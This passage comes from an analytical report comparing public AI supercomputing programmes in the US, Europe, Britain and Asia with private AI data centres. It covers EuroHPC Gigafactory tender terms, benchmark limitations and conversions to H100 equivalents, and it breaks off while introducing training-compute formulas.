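Solstice would change public computing's position more than anything else in the table. It would have about as many accelerators as the Zhengzhou machine, and each of Solstice's would be more than twice as fast as an H100. Nvidia said scientists would use the Argonne systems to train frontier models for open science. NAIRR's machines are far too small for that.

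The government used to buy a supercomputer and own all of its time. Under the new partnerships, an Energy Department official told Reuters in October 2025, the department would host the machines, the companies would provide the hardware and capital, and both sides would share the computing. The companies get computing time, laboratory scientists as early users of their chips, and a site with power and cooling, which are hard to find quickly. The department gets machines sooner than through an ordinary purchase, which can take years. The two Oak Ridge systems together involve about $1 billion of public and private money.

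Solstice's value to outside researchers depends on how the partners divide its time. An even split would give the department the equivalent of 50,000 accelerators, about 37 times the number of H100-class chips on NAIRR's list. But the department could reserve its half for Genesis projects chosen by the laboratories, which might leave little for university teams. Solstice is public computing only to the extent that people outside the partnership can apply to use it.

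Under the original schedule, Equinox and Lux should be running by now, and Discovery is still years away. None of the new machines is in the top five of the November 2026 TOP500, but Equinox and Lux could be running and rank lower or be missing from the list. Frontier and Aurora are still the main machines for outside scientists who need thousands of accelerators.

### Advice from the National Academies, and a bill in Congress

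NSF asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how it should run its research computing. The committee's report, *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026), came out in November. According to the summary in the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, the basic problem is that the number of users and hardware costs are both rising faster than public investment. The committee, chaired by computer scientist Daniel Reed, wants NSF to form partnerships with other agencies and vendors, and to give computing a higher place within NSF. It also wants NSF to concentrate on what researchers and students need most and can't get from their own universities.

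A bill in Congress, the CREATE AI Act, would write NAIRR into law. Four senators, two from each party, reintroduced it in April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026). Their version would give NSF's director one year from enactment to establish the resource. In June the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to advance an amended version of the House bill, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025).

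## Official records: Europe, Britain and other national programmes

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body that buys supercomputers jointly with European countries and offers part of their time to researchers and companies across the continent. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has a capacity of about 24,000 H100e. The EU wants up to seven larger sites, called AI Gigafactories, which private companies would own and public authorities would buy time on. None exists yet, and in early December 2026 companies could still bid to build them. Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and Canada run their own programmes on different terms.

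### How EuroHPC works

EuroHPC dates from 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. Its board consists of the European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). Some of the states, such as Britain, are outside the EU. Three EU programmes supply about €4.1 billion, mostly from the digital technology and research budgets, and the states match the EU's contribution.

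EuroHPC owns the largest machines, and a national centre runs each one. The EU pays up to half the cost of these machines and gets a share of the computing time in proportion to its payment. The host country, or the group of countries that paid the rest, allocates the remaining time by its own rules. On LUMI in Finland, for example, half the time is open to applicants from all over Europe, and the other half belongs to the countries that helped to buy the machine. Only researchers from those countries, which include Finland, can apply for both halves.

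The number of machines EuroHPC has is unclear because its publications conflict over whether Alice Recoque, in France, has been deployed. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) includes it among 12 machines deployed as of July. But EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), from November, gives 2027 as the expected arrival date. Until Alice Recoque arrives, JUPITER is EuroHPC's only machine of the top class. Some large public machines in Europe are outside EuroHPC, such as Switzerland's Alps, on which Swiss researchers trained the Apertus language model.

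### AI Factories and who can use them

An AI Factory is a public supercomputing centre with a machine suited to AI and staff who help companies use it. There are 19, in 16 countries, and many are still being set up. Another 13 places have an Antenna, an office that gives local companies advice and remote access to an AI Factory elsewhere. EuroHPC puts the total investment in both at €2.6 billion. A March slide deck, *High-Performance Computing* (2026), lists 15 new supercomputers and one major upgrade, which together should increase the network's AI computing capacity fivefold. The largest AI Factories should each have around 25,000 advanced processors, which would make them about as big as JUPITER.

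Applicants choose between several tracks, which the same slides describe:

| Track | Intended for | Length of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Testing how a program performs | 2 or 3 months | 2 weeks |
| Development | Writing and improving software | 6 or 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Regular | Large scientific projects | 12 months | 4 months |
| Extreme scale | The largest scientific projects | 12 months | 6 months |
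| AI and data-intensive | Scientific projects that use AI | 12 months | 1 month |
| Industrial innovation | Start-ups and other companies | Depends on the size | Faster than the science tracks |

Each track's waiting time starts at its cut-off date. The two largest science tracks have only two cut-offs a year, so a researcher who just misses one could wait almost a year for an extreme-scale decision. That delay is tolerable for a climate simulation, but an AI model that was worth building at the start of the wait may be out of date by the end.

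The industrial track has three sizes, called Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale, and is free for smaller companies doing innovative work. When it opened in 2025, Fast Lane grants went up to 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about 70 accelerators for a month, and companies that needed more applied for Large Scale. The Fast Lane maximum is more than the average NAIRR team in the United States receives, which is 33,000 hours on a generous estimate, but an eighth of what the cancer researchers in Henan used for one training run.

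EuroHPC is therefore a shared portal like ACCESS, but it covers many countries. According to the March slides, the AI Factories and Antennas "will operate as a federated network" with shared resources and secure access across borders. This was still a plan, and the slides include no example of a job run on several sites at once.

### The plan for AI Gigafactories

The Commission first asked companies in 2025 whether they were interested in building much larger sites. It had four or five in mind and received 76 proposals from 16 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. EuroHPC had no legal power to support such sites until Council Regulation 2026/150 came into force on 20 January 2026.

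The regulation allows two kinds of public support. The EU and the host country can pay part of the cost of the computers upfront, or promise to buy computing time once the site is running. EuroHPC JU expected bidders to choose between the two, according to its official questions and answers from before the call. The call published on 30 July offered only the purchase of computing time.

The rules are in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). A full-size site must have three to four times the capacity of JUPITER, and there are two sizes:

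| | Medium (Lot 1) | Large (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum at opening | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum after expansion | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| EU money for the first phase, per project | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money for the expansion, per project | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum power for computers after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

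The minimum of 100,000 chips applies only to the three large gigafactories, and only after they expand, although *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) and other reports apply it to every site. Together, the seven sites would open with at least 220,000 H100e and grow to at least 600,000.

The headline budget is up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money. The EU has set aside €1 billion for the first phase, which host countries must at least match, but the other €4 billion from the EU depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments have yet to agree. Without that €4 billion, the public authorities would have no money for the expansion, and the sites could remain at their opening size. At that size, the medium sites would be about as large as JUPITER is now. Sedlák writes in *Sliby vs.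 realita* that the Commission at first wanted to invest €20 billion itself.

The timetable is also slow by the standards of AI. A consortium has up to 18 months after signing a contract to open the site, and another 12 months to finish the expansion once the money for it is available. If the first contracts are signed in 2027, a site could open as late as the second half of 2028 and reach full size a year or more later. Even then, a large site that just met the minimum would be about half the size of xAI's Colossus in March 2025.

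### What the public would get

Public bodies own JUPITER and decide who uses all of it, whereas at a Gigafactory they would be one customer among several. The EU's payments can't exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, and the host country would normally pay the same amount. To receive the full €100 million for the first phase of a medium site, a consortium must therefore spend about €590 million on equipment. It must also pay for the building and the running costs. EuroHPC expects a complete site to cost at least €4–5 billion.

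How much computing the public money buys depends on the price, which bidders propose. Suppose a large site charges €2 per H100-hour, a plausible commercial rate. In the first phase the EU and the host country would spend €400 million over five years:

*€400 million ÷ €2 = 200 million hours, or 40 million hours a year.*

That is about 4,600 accelerators running continuously, or 11% of the site's opening minimum. At half the price, it would be 9,100. At either price, public authorities would control much less computing at the new site than at JUPITER. Their share could grow with the expansion, but so far there is no budget for that.

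They also can't use all of that time for training. EuroHPC wants to buy a finished service instead of bare machines, and it divides that service into three layers. The bottom layer gives expert users direct access to the accelerators. The middle layer adds ready-made software for building, training and adapting models. The top layer offers existing models that a town council or small company could use without AI specialists. At a large site, 60% of the public time would initially go to the lower two layers and 40% to the top one. On the €2 assumption, this would leave about 2,700 accelerators for people who want to build their own models. At a medium site, the split would be half and half.

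These averages are a poor guide to the largest possible job, because a public user might need many accelerators for a month and none for the rest of the year. Under the specifications, when public authorities ask for it, the consortium should provide the resources for a very heavy workload, such as training a large model, as one undivided allocation and with priority. But it only has to do so "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible", and both sides must agree on the arrangements. A consortium whose commercial customers have already booked the machine could probably refuse. This clause may matter more than the number of chips if EuroHPC wants European universities to train large models there.

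The call handles distributed sites better. A Gigafactory may have several sites, even in different countries, but at least one must reach 75,000 H100e by itself. This stops a consortium from adding up small data centres and calling them one large machine. Smaller sites can provide backup or take over some of the work, and fast fibre must connect them to the main one. The public also buys most of its time from the largest sites. In a project with 40,000 accelerators in one country and 10,000 in another, four fifths of the EU's money would go to the first.

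### Delays and announced bids

EuroHPC moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that no bids had arrived. This is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and consortia rarely submit such large bids early.

On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for the medium sites again, to 4 February 2027. It explained in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) that countries needed time to finish their budgets and commit the money. A bid depends on this commitment because the host country has to match the EU's payment. Under the rules explained before the call, commitments had to be firm six weeks before bidding closed. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la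 convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported on 30 November that the deadline for the large sites had since moved too, to 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare.

With bidding still open, there is no official list of bidders. Several groups have announced plans, though:

- **Nordic and Baltic countries.** Nokia, Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton plan a project called AI Gigafactory Northern. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, lists sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia, plus one in Sweden without a location yet. Nokia would supply the network between them.
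- **Spain.** The national government and Catalonia have joined Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing in a bid for a large site.
- **Portugal.** The state development bank is steering a bid for Sines, a port with undersea cables and plenty of power. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) puts the public money for computing time at up to €200 million, which EuroHPC would match.
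- **Czech Republic.** České Radiokomunikace, which is already building the country's largest data centre near Prague, wants to extend it into a Gigafactory. Its partners include Multiverse, which is also in the Spanish consortium.

The Nordic-Baltic plan is the closest of these to a pool in the usual sense, because its partners want to run four sites as one. But under the 75,000 rule, one of the four would itself have to be a very large data centre.

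The delays have annoyed some of the bidders. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the Czech project, told Sedlák that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional, and that Europe needed to invest in AI infrastructure instead of waiting for more paperwork. He has an obvious interest in a quick decision, but the official plans also show repeated delays. EuroHPC expected to publish the call in February, then in spring, then in early July, and the deadlines have slipped since.

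### Is there enough demand?

Critics doubt that Europe has enough users for seven such sites. Researchers at interface, a Berlin think tank, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, raised the question of demand in 2025, before the call. The digital policy group Open Future raised it again in September 2026 in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*. The public share is small, so a Gigafactory has to sell most of its computing time to other customers. The customers big enough to fill it soon are probably American cloud companies, which the EU says it wants to depend on less. The specifications allow these companies to be main customers and exempt the services they sell from some rules on European control. Open Future also thinks that building at this scale commits Europe to a kind of AI that needs such large sites, when European companies and researchers might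 do better with something smaller.

Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, is more concerned about the companies that will build the sites. He notes that private partners must cover 66% of the capital cost and concludes that the sites look more like a subsidy for private enterprise than a public resource.

The Commission argues that European demand will follow, and that public purchases make the investment less risky until it does. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called the response from the private sector "overwhelming" in September 2025. But the 76 proposals came from groups that wanted to build sites with public support, so they are weak evidence of how many people would pay to use one. The call does require bidders to show evidence of customers, such as letters of intent or signed contracts, and to explain how they will move from a few large customers to many European ones. The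 Czech bid shows some sign of such customers. Multiverse and the German company Polarise want to take tens of megawatts between them, though the minimum for a full medium site is 120 megawatts.

Buying time does protect taxpayers in one respect, because payments start only when the site is running. If a consortium never finishes its site, the public loses years but little money. If the site opens but fails to find customers, private investors take most of the loss. But public authorities will own nothing at the end of the five years, although accelerators that old would not be worth much. In any case, researchers who want to train large models will depend more on the best-efforts clause.

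European control will also have limits. A company controlled from within the EU must lead each project, all operational data must stay in the EU, and each site should run on European software within four years of opening, but most of the chips will be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. EuroHPC told bidders in June that sites with American chips must comply with any US restrictions on their use. The US government could therefore still influence who trains what on these chips.

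### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain joined EuroHPC in 2024 and hosts one of the 13 Antennas, but its main programme is the national AI Research Resource (AIRR). AIRR began with two machines that the government paid for and universities run. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with an H100-class GPU. Dawn in Cambridge is older and has about 1,000 Intel GPUs. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million for another system in Cambridge, with AMD chips.

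Isambard-AI has four times as many H100-class accelerators as all the federally supported machines on NAIRR's list combined. A British team with the whole machine for a month would have about 3.9 million accelerator-hours, nearly ten times what the Henan researchers needed.

UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, runs competitions in which researchers and smaller companies can win free use of the machines. The government also keeps some time for its own priorities, including the work of the AI Security Institute. Like NAIRR, AIRR therefore gives many users modest amounts of time, but it has more room for a few big projects if ministers want them.

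The government's plan from July 2025 is to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, to 420 "AI exaflops". This unit flatters the machines. Isambard-AI's 21 AI exaflops are for 8-bit numbers and also assume that the chips can skip many of the zeros in a calculation, which most training can't exploit. If the target uses the same unit, it amounts to

*420 ÷ 21 × 5,448 ≈ 109,000 H100e.*

This is about the size of one large Gigafactory after expansion. The plan doesn't require it all to be at one site, and if the government spreads it over several, the largest British training run will grow by much less than twentyfold.

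### Japan, South Korea, India and Canada

The four programmes below differ mainly in who owns the accelerators. The figures are from 2025, when all four governments were planning to add more accelerators, so more are probably in use now.

| Country | Accelerators (2025) | Owner | Eligible users | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 6,128 H200s in one machine, ABCI 3.0 | AIST, a national research institute | Universities, institutes and companies | Charged by use |
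| South Korea | About 13,000 bought by the government | The state, with the chips at private cloud companies | Universities, start-ups and national AI projects | Subsidised |
| India | About 38,000 on offer | Private cloud companies | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | About 65 rupees an hour on average, after subsidy |
| Canada | About 1,500 H100s in four main clusters | Universities | Academic researchers | Free |

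India has by far the most accelerators in the table, and its price is low. A run of 400,000 hours would cost 26 million rupees, or roughly $300,000. India's scheme can serve far more start-ups than Japan's, but its accelerators are of several types and belong to many companies in different data centres. Japan's are all in one machine, which may well make them more useful for training a single large model.

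South Korea is in between. Its accelerators are concentrated at a few cloud companies, and the government can reserve large blocks of them for the teams it has chosen to build national language models. Canada's university clusters are the smallest, and even the largest of them has only 640 H100s. Canadian companies mostly can't use these clusters, so the government has set up a separate C$300 million fund to help smaller firms pay for commercial computing.

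## Benchmarks and inventories: how much AI computing public machines hold

El Capitan, the fastest public supercomputer whose AI speed is well documented, is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, compared with about 1.1 million for the largest company data centre. The TOP500 doesn't show most of this gap because it ranks machines on 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. Official national totals are no better, since they add up machines that can't work together on one job. Chip counts are a better guide, although researchers often have to estimate them from satellite images and press releases.

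### What Linpack and HPL-MxP measure

The TOP500 uses a test called High Performance Linpack (HPL). The machine solves one enormous set of simultaneous equations, and the set is dense, meaning that every equation can involve every unknown. All the arithmetic has to be at 64 bits. Solving for N unknowns takes about ⅔N³ operations, so the score is

*speed = ⅔N³ ÷ running time.*

Teams usually choose the largest N that fits in the machine's memory. Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) gives N as 37,647,359 for LineShine's run. A run of that size requires 3.6 × 10²² operations, which take four and a half hours at 2.198 exaflop/s. The numbers in the equations would fill about 11 of the machine's 13 petabytes of memory.

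The method eliminates unknowns as in school algebra, but on a huge scale. The program processes a narrow strip of columns, sends the result to the other processors, and uses it to update the rest of the table by multiplying matrices. At first the multiplication takes nearly all the time, which suits accelerators. As the remaining table shrinks, there is less to multiply, and the processors spend more time waiting for the network.

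Getting a good Linpack score takes a lot of tuning. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes how Aurora went from 0.585 exaflop/s on 5,439 nodes to 1.012 exaflop/s on 9,234. In the larger run, nodes averaged 79% of the speed of a node working alone. A delay in one part of the network could stall processors everywhere, because they all had to finish a shared exchange before continuing. The team rewrote part of the communication to contain such stalls. AI training has the same weakness when it averages gradients, so a good Linpack score is some evidence that a machine's processors can work together for several hours.

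A machine's TOP500 rank is poor evidence of how fast it would train a model, mainly because the ranking is based on 64-bit arithmetic and AI training mostly uses lower precision. Chip designers increasingly favour low precision at the expense of 64-bit arithmetic. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) point out in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs are slower at 64 bits than the H100 generation they replace. A university that swapped its H100s for the same number of Blackwells could fall in the TOP500 while becoming much better at AI.

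Dongarra and Luszczek's benchmark, HPL-MxP, tries to correct for this. The letters MxP stand for mixed precision. The machine solves the same kind of equations in a different way:

1. It does the main elimination at low precision, typically 16 bits, and gets an approximate answer.
2. It measures the error of that answer at 64 bits and corrects it.
3. It repeats the correction until the answer is as accurate as HPL requires. A run that needs more than 50 rounds is invalid.

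The score is again about ⅔N³ divided by the total time, which includes the corrections. Since the operation count is the same, a machine's HPL-MxP score divided by its HPL score shows how much it gains from low precision. Aurora gains a factor of 11.5, El Capitan 9.2 and Frontier 8.4, according to TOP500 (2026).

HPL-MxP is closer to AI training, which also consists mostly of low-precision matrix multiplication, but it isn't a training test. Judging by the problem size that Goto and colleagues report, Aurora's run took about three hours, while a large training run lasts weeks or months. During that time chips fail, and the program has to keep reading data and saving its state. Training also multiplies many smaller matrices instead of one giant one, which makes it harder to keep the chips busy. MLPerf, a benchmark that times the training of actual models, would be a better guide, but Pilz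 and colleagues found that few owners had adopted either it or HPL-MxP.

### LineShine in H100 equivalents

LineShine is the best example of how far the rankings can diverge. It has no GPUs. Each of its 22,680 nodes contains two Chinese LX2 processors with 304 cores each, and every core has a built-in unit for multiplying matrices. Dongarra puts the LX2's peak 16-bit performance at 241 teraflop/s, about a quarter of an H100's. LineShine's builders have not disclosed who manufactures the chip.

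The machine's speed depends heavily on what is being measured:

| Measure | LineShine's speed |
|---|---|
| HPCG, a test that depends mostly on moving data | 0.022 exaflop/s |
| HPL | 2.198 exaflop/s |
| Theoretical peak at 64 bits | 2.7 exaflop/s |
| HPL-MxP | 7.92 exaflop/s |
| Theoretical peak at 16 bits | 11 exaflop/s |
| Theoretical peak at 8 bits | 40 exa-operations per second |

LineShine ranked first on HPL and HPCG in June 2026, but fourth on HPL-MxP, where its score was only 3.6 times its HPL score. TOP500 attributes this small gain to the machine's lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators.

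An H100's peak is 1,979 teraflop/s at 8 bits and half as much, about 990, at 16. Both are dense figures, without the skipping of zeros that Britain's "AI exaflops" assume. Dividing LineShine's peaks by them gives:

*16 bits: 11 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 11,000 H100e*

*8 bits: 40.2 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 20,000 H100e*

The second figure is higher because LineShine is nearly four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while an H100 is twice as fast. But LineShine's 8-bit speed is for integers, and 8-bit training normally uses floating-point numbers. Dongarra doesn't list an 8-bit floating-point format among those the LX2 supports. The better estimate for training is therefore 11,000.

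At 16 bits, LineShine, the world's top-ranked supercomputer, has less than half the capacity of fifth-ranked JUPITER. It also draws far more power, 42 megawatts during the HPL run against JUPITER's 16, according to TOP500 (2026). Microsoft's Eagle, ranked seventh, also has more 16-bit capacity than LineShine. Pilz and colleagues put Eagle's 8-bit speed at 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, equivalent to about 14,700 H100s. LineShine is very good at simulation, though, which was a large part of what its designers wanted.

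### The November 2026 list

The top ten systems on the TOP500 list did not change in November, and only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers*, connects this with AI data centres taking the new hardware. If so, the list is becoming a worse guide to the world's computing power at a time when the total is growing fastest.

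The list also undercounts some countries' machines. Xinhua reported that the United States had 163 systems and China 18, which put China seventh. The ranking reflects who submits machines more than who has them. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, and Pilz and colleagues think they probably wanted to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. LineShine was an exception, but no other big Chinese machine joined the list in November. The Zhengzhou node isn't in the top ten, although it may well have several times LineShine's AI capacity. Some American machines are missing too. The Next Platform (2025) names NCSA in Illinois among the centres that boycott the list, though these centres may run the test privately when they set up a new machine.

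### Why national totals mislead

Governments often announce a single national total. China's industry ministry put the country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,185 exaflop/s at the end of June 2026 (Xinhua, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, 2026). The figure six months earlier, from a different agency, the National Data Administration, was 1,590 (Global Times, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power as digital integration gains*, 2026). These totals show that capacity is growing quickly, but they are nearly useless for judging what anyone could train.

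Neither report gives the precision, which changes the H100 equivalent by a factor of two. The June total equals about 2.2 million H100s if it is for 16-bit arithmetic, or about 1.1 million if it is for 8-bit. On the lower reading, all of China would have about as much AI computing as one American data centre, Colossus 2. The market research firm IDC counts China's capacity at 16 bits, so the higher reading may be right, but the ministry could be using a different convention or adding up figures that local operators reported at different precisions. Pilz and colleagues found that Chinese announcements often omit the precision.

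Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers worldwide had sold 20.2 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025. The Chinese total for that date is between 0.8 and 1.6 million H100e, or 4 to 8% of the world total. The comparison is rough because some of the chips sold were not yet running.

A total in H100 equivalents (H100e) depends on the precision at which chips are compared. As of March 2025, the Chinese machines in Pilz and colleagues' dataset totaled 110,000 H100e. The researchers calculated this by dividing each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports by an H100's 8-bit speed. Many Chinese chips gain little or no speed below 16 bits, so this method rates them lower than a 16-bit comparison would. At 16 bits, the same machines total about 190,000 H100e. The choice matters much less for American machines, because most of them use chips that speed up at 8 bits as the H100 does.

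The number of cards is an even worse measure of training capacity. Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China under American export rules, and it has about one seventh of an H100's raw speed. A centre with 70,000 H20s therefore has the training capacity of about 10,000 H100s, though it would do much better at running trained models, which depends more on memory. Without a list of the GPU models in SCNet, there is no good way to convert its 250,000 GPUs into H100 equivalents.

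Counting planned systems can also inflate a total. Pilz and colleagues' dataset listed about 830,000 H100s and H200s in operation in early 2025, and another 920,000 H100s in systems that owners had only announced. Including the announced systems would have more than doubled the count. The difference can also be large at a single site. One report suggests that Huawei's campus at Horinger could eventually have as many as 50 buildings, but only three were running AI chips in August 2026.

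Adding up the capacity of separate sites is the mistake that matters most for training, because a job that needs one site can use at most the largest cluster. The National Data Administration counted 42 large AI clusters in China at the end of 2025. Even if they held the entire national total, which they don't, the average cluster would have 38 exaflop/s, or about 38,000 H100e at 16 bits.

The ministry also reported that 71.4% of the country's computing facilities were in use. This probably means customers had rented them or were running something on them. It is different from the utilisation of a training run, because a centre could have every accelerator rented out and still achieve only 40% of their peak speed.

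### How Epoch AI counts machines

Because owners don't have to report their machines, Epoch AI and its collaborators build inventories from public evidence. For the 2025 dataset, Pilz and colleagues ran web searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering six years in 12-day windows. A language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, which gave about 2,500 possible machines. The researchers checked these by hand, removed duplicates, and added machines from the TOP500 and other lists. Two analysts searched separately in Chinese.

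A machine counted only if all its chips were on one campus and it had at least 1% of the speed of the leading machine of its day. The analysis also excluded planned systems, likely duplicates, and entries that might combine several sites, which left 470 of the original 825 entries. These rules avoid most of the problems with national totals, but the inventory still misses machines that nobody has written about.

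The dataset covers 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, but very unevenly. It includes about 43% of Meta's chips and none of Apple's. It includes perhaps 20 to 37% of all H100s, but less than 4% of the AI chips Google designs for itself. Public machines are probably the best covered. The dataset is therefore decent for comparing the largest public and private machines, but weak for estimating totals.

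Its most important result for public computing is that, between 2019 and early 2025, the speed of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, while that of the leading public machines grew by a factor of 1.9. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although it is based on a few dozen machines. At these rates, the ratio of company to public speed doubles about every two years. Companies' share of all the computing in the dataset rose from under 40% to about 80% over the same period.

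In March 2025, El Capitan, the largest public machine identified, had 22% of the speed of Colossus. El Capitan can perform 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. Its TOP500 rank has barely changed since then, but it now has only about 4% of the capacity of the largest private site. The gap has grown much faster than the earlier trend suggested, partly because large public machines arrive only every few years. One new public machine the size of Solstice would close much of the gap.

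### The largest AI data centres

Epoch AI's newer inventory follows individual data centres over time and relies less on what owners announce. Its researchers estimate a site's power supply from satellite images, permits and company statements, then work out how much computing that power could support with the chips the company mostly uses. A few owners, including the owner of Colossus 2, have disclosed their chips directly. Epoch AI expects the true capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80% of the time for sites that have held the record for size, and within a factor of 1.5 as often for other sites.

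This inventory covers about 26% of the world's AI computing, but its makers looked for the biggest sites first, so they have probably found most of those. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These are the five largest sites by late 2026, with two other American and Chinese sites and Horinger for comparison:

| Data centre | Main users | H100e at 8 bits | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
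| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1.1 million | July 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 1.0 million | October 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1.0 million | November 2026 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Not named | 990,000 | November 2026 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 820,000 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 740,000 | June 2026 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Alibaba | 130,000 | January 2026 |
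| Huawei Horinger | Huawei | 81,000 | August 2026 |

The figures for the top five were projections when Epoch AI compiled the list, so a site that opened late would have less capacity than listed. The largest capacity Epoch AI had already observed was 760,000 H100e, at Prometheus in May. El Capitan would have only about 6% of even that capacity.

The H100e figures are upper limits on what one training run at a site could use. A data centre's owner may divide it between several jobs, or use much of it to serve customers, even if a single network connects all the servers. The figures for public machines are upper limits too, because other users are waiting in the queue.

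Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how the estimates work by tracking the Horinger site, in Inner Mongolia, building by building. The moving fans of a working cooling tower leave coloured traces in satellite images, which Epoch AI treats as a sign that the building is in operation. The first AI building was running by June 2025, with about 19,000 H100e. A second brought the total to 41,000 in May 2026, and a third to 81,000 in August. Another should bring it to 104,000 around the end of December. The chip count also depends on assumptions, such as the share of racks that are full. Epoch AI used 76%, the reported average for the surrounding area.

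Horinger has a capacity of 81,000 H100e, about 7% of Colossus 2's, though a typical error for a site of this kind could move that share to 5% or 11%. Horinger has nearly twice El Capitan's capacity, and Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger still. So even though Chinese companies have much less access to advanced chips than American ones, they have larger data centres than any that public researchers in Europe or the United States can use.

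### The main public machines

The table below shows the computing power of public machines in H100e, based on dense peak speeds at 16 bits. It excludes anything still planned. Colossus 2 would have roughly the same 1.1 million H100e at this precision, because its Nvidia chips, like the H100, are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

The TOP500's core counts for JUPITER and Alps can be converted to chip counts. The list counts each GH200 chip as 204 cores, 72 in its CPU and 132 in its H100-class GPU, so JUPITER's 4,801,344 cores come to 23,536 chips and Alps's 2,121,600 cores to 10,400. The H200s in Japan's ABCI 3.0 have more memory than H100s but the same peak speed.

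Aurora's figure is a minimum because it comes from the machine's HPL-MxP score of 11.64 exaflop/s, and no machine reaches its theoretical peak on that test. El Capitan reached only 38% of its peak, so Aurora's peak could easily be two or three times the figure shown. The Zhengzhou estimate is the least certain because it is based on a television slogan and the precision is not stated.

No single job could run on all these machines at once, so adding up the column would repeat the mistake of the national totals. Even that sum would be less than a quarter of the figure for Colossus 2.

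| Machine | Country | TOP500 rank, November 2026 | H100e at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | United States | 2 | 44,000 |
| SCNet core node, Zhengzhou | China | Not in the top ten | 25,000–50,000 |
| JUPITER | Germany | 5 | 23,500 |
| Frontier | United States | 3 | 14,600 |
| Aurora | United States | 4 | At least 11,700 |
| LineShine | China | 1 | 11,000 |
| Alps | Switzerland | 10 | 10,400 |
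| ABCI 3.0 | Japan | Not in the top ten | 6,100 |
| Isambard-AI | Britain | Not in the top ten | 5,400 |
| Fugaku | Japan | 9 | 2,200 |
| Vista | United States | Not in the top ten | 600 |

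## Calculations: what a public pool could train, compared with frontier runs

A team using all of JUPITER for 90 days could complete a training run of about 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is three times the estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, but only 7% of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run as of late 2026. Few public users could get a whole machine for three months, so the practical share is much lower. These figures come from two short formulas that anyone can apply to another machine.

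### The two formulas

The first formula gives the computing that a model needs:

*training compute ≈ 6 × N × D*

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training data. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting a token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which is 2 FLOP. Working out the gradient takes about twice as much, another 4 FLOP.

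Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

*6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

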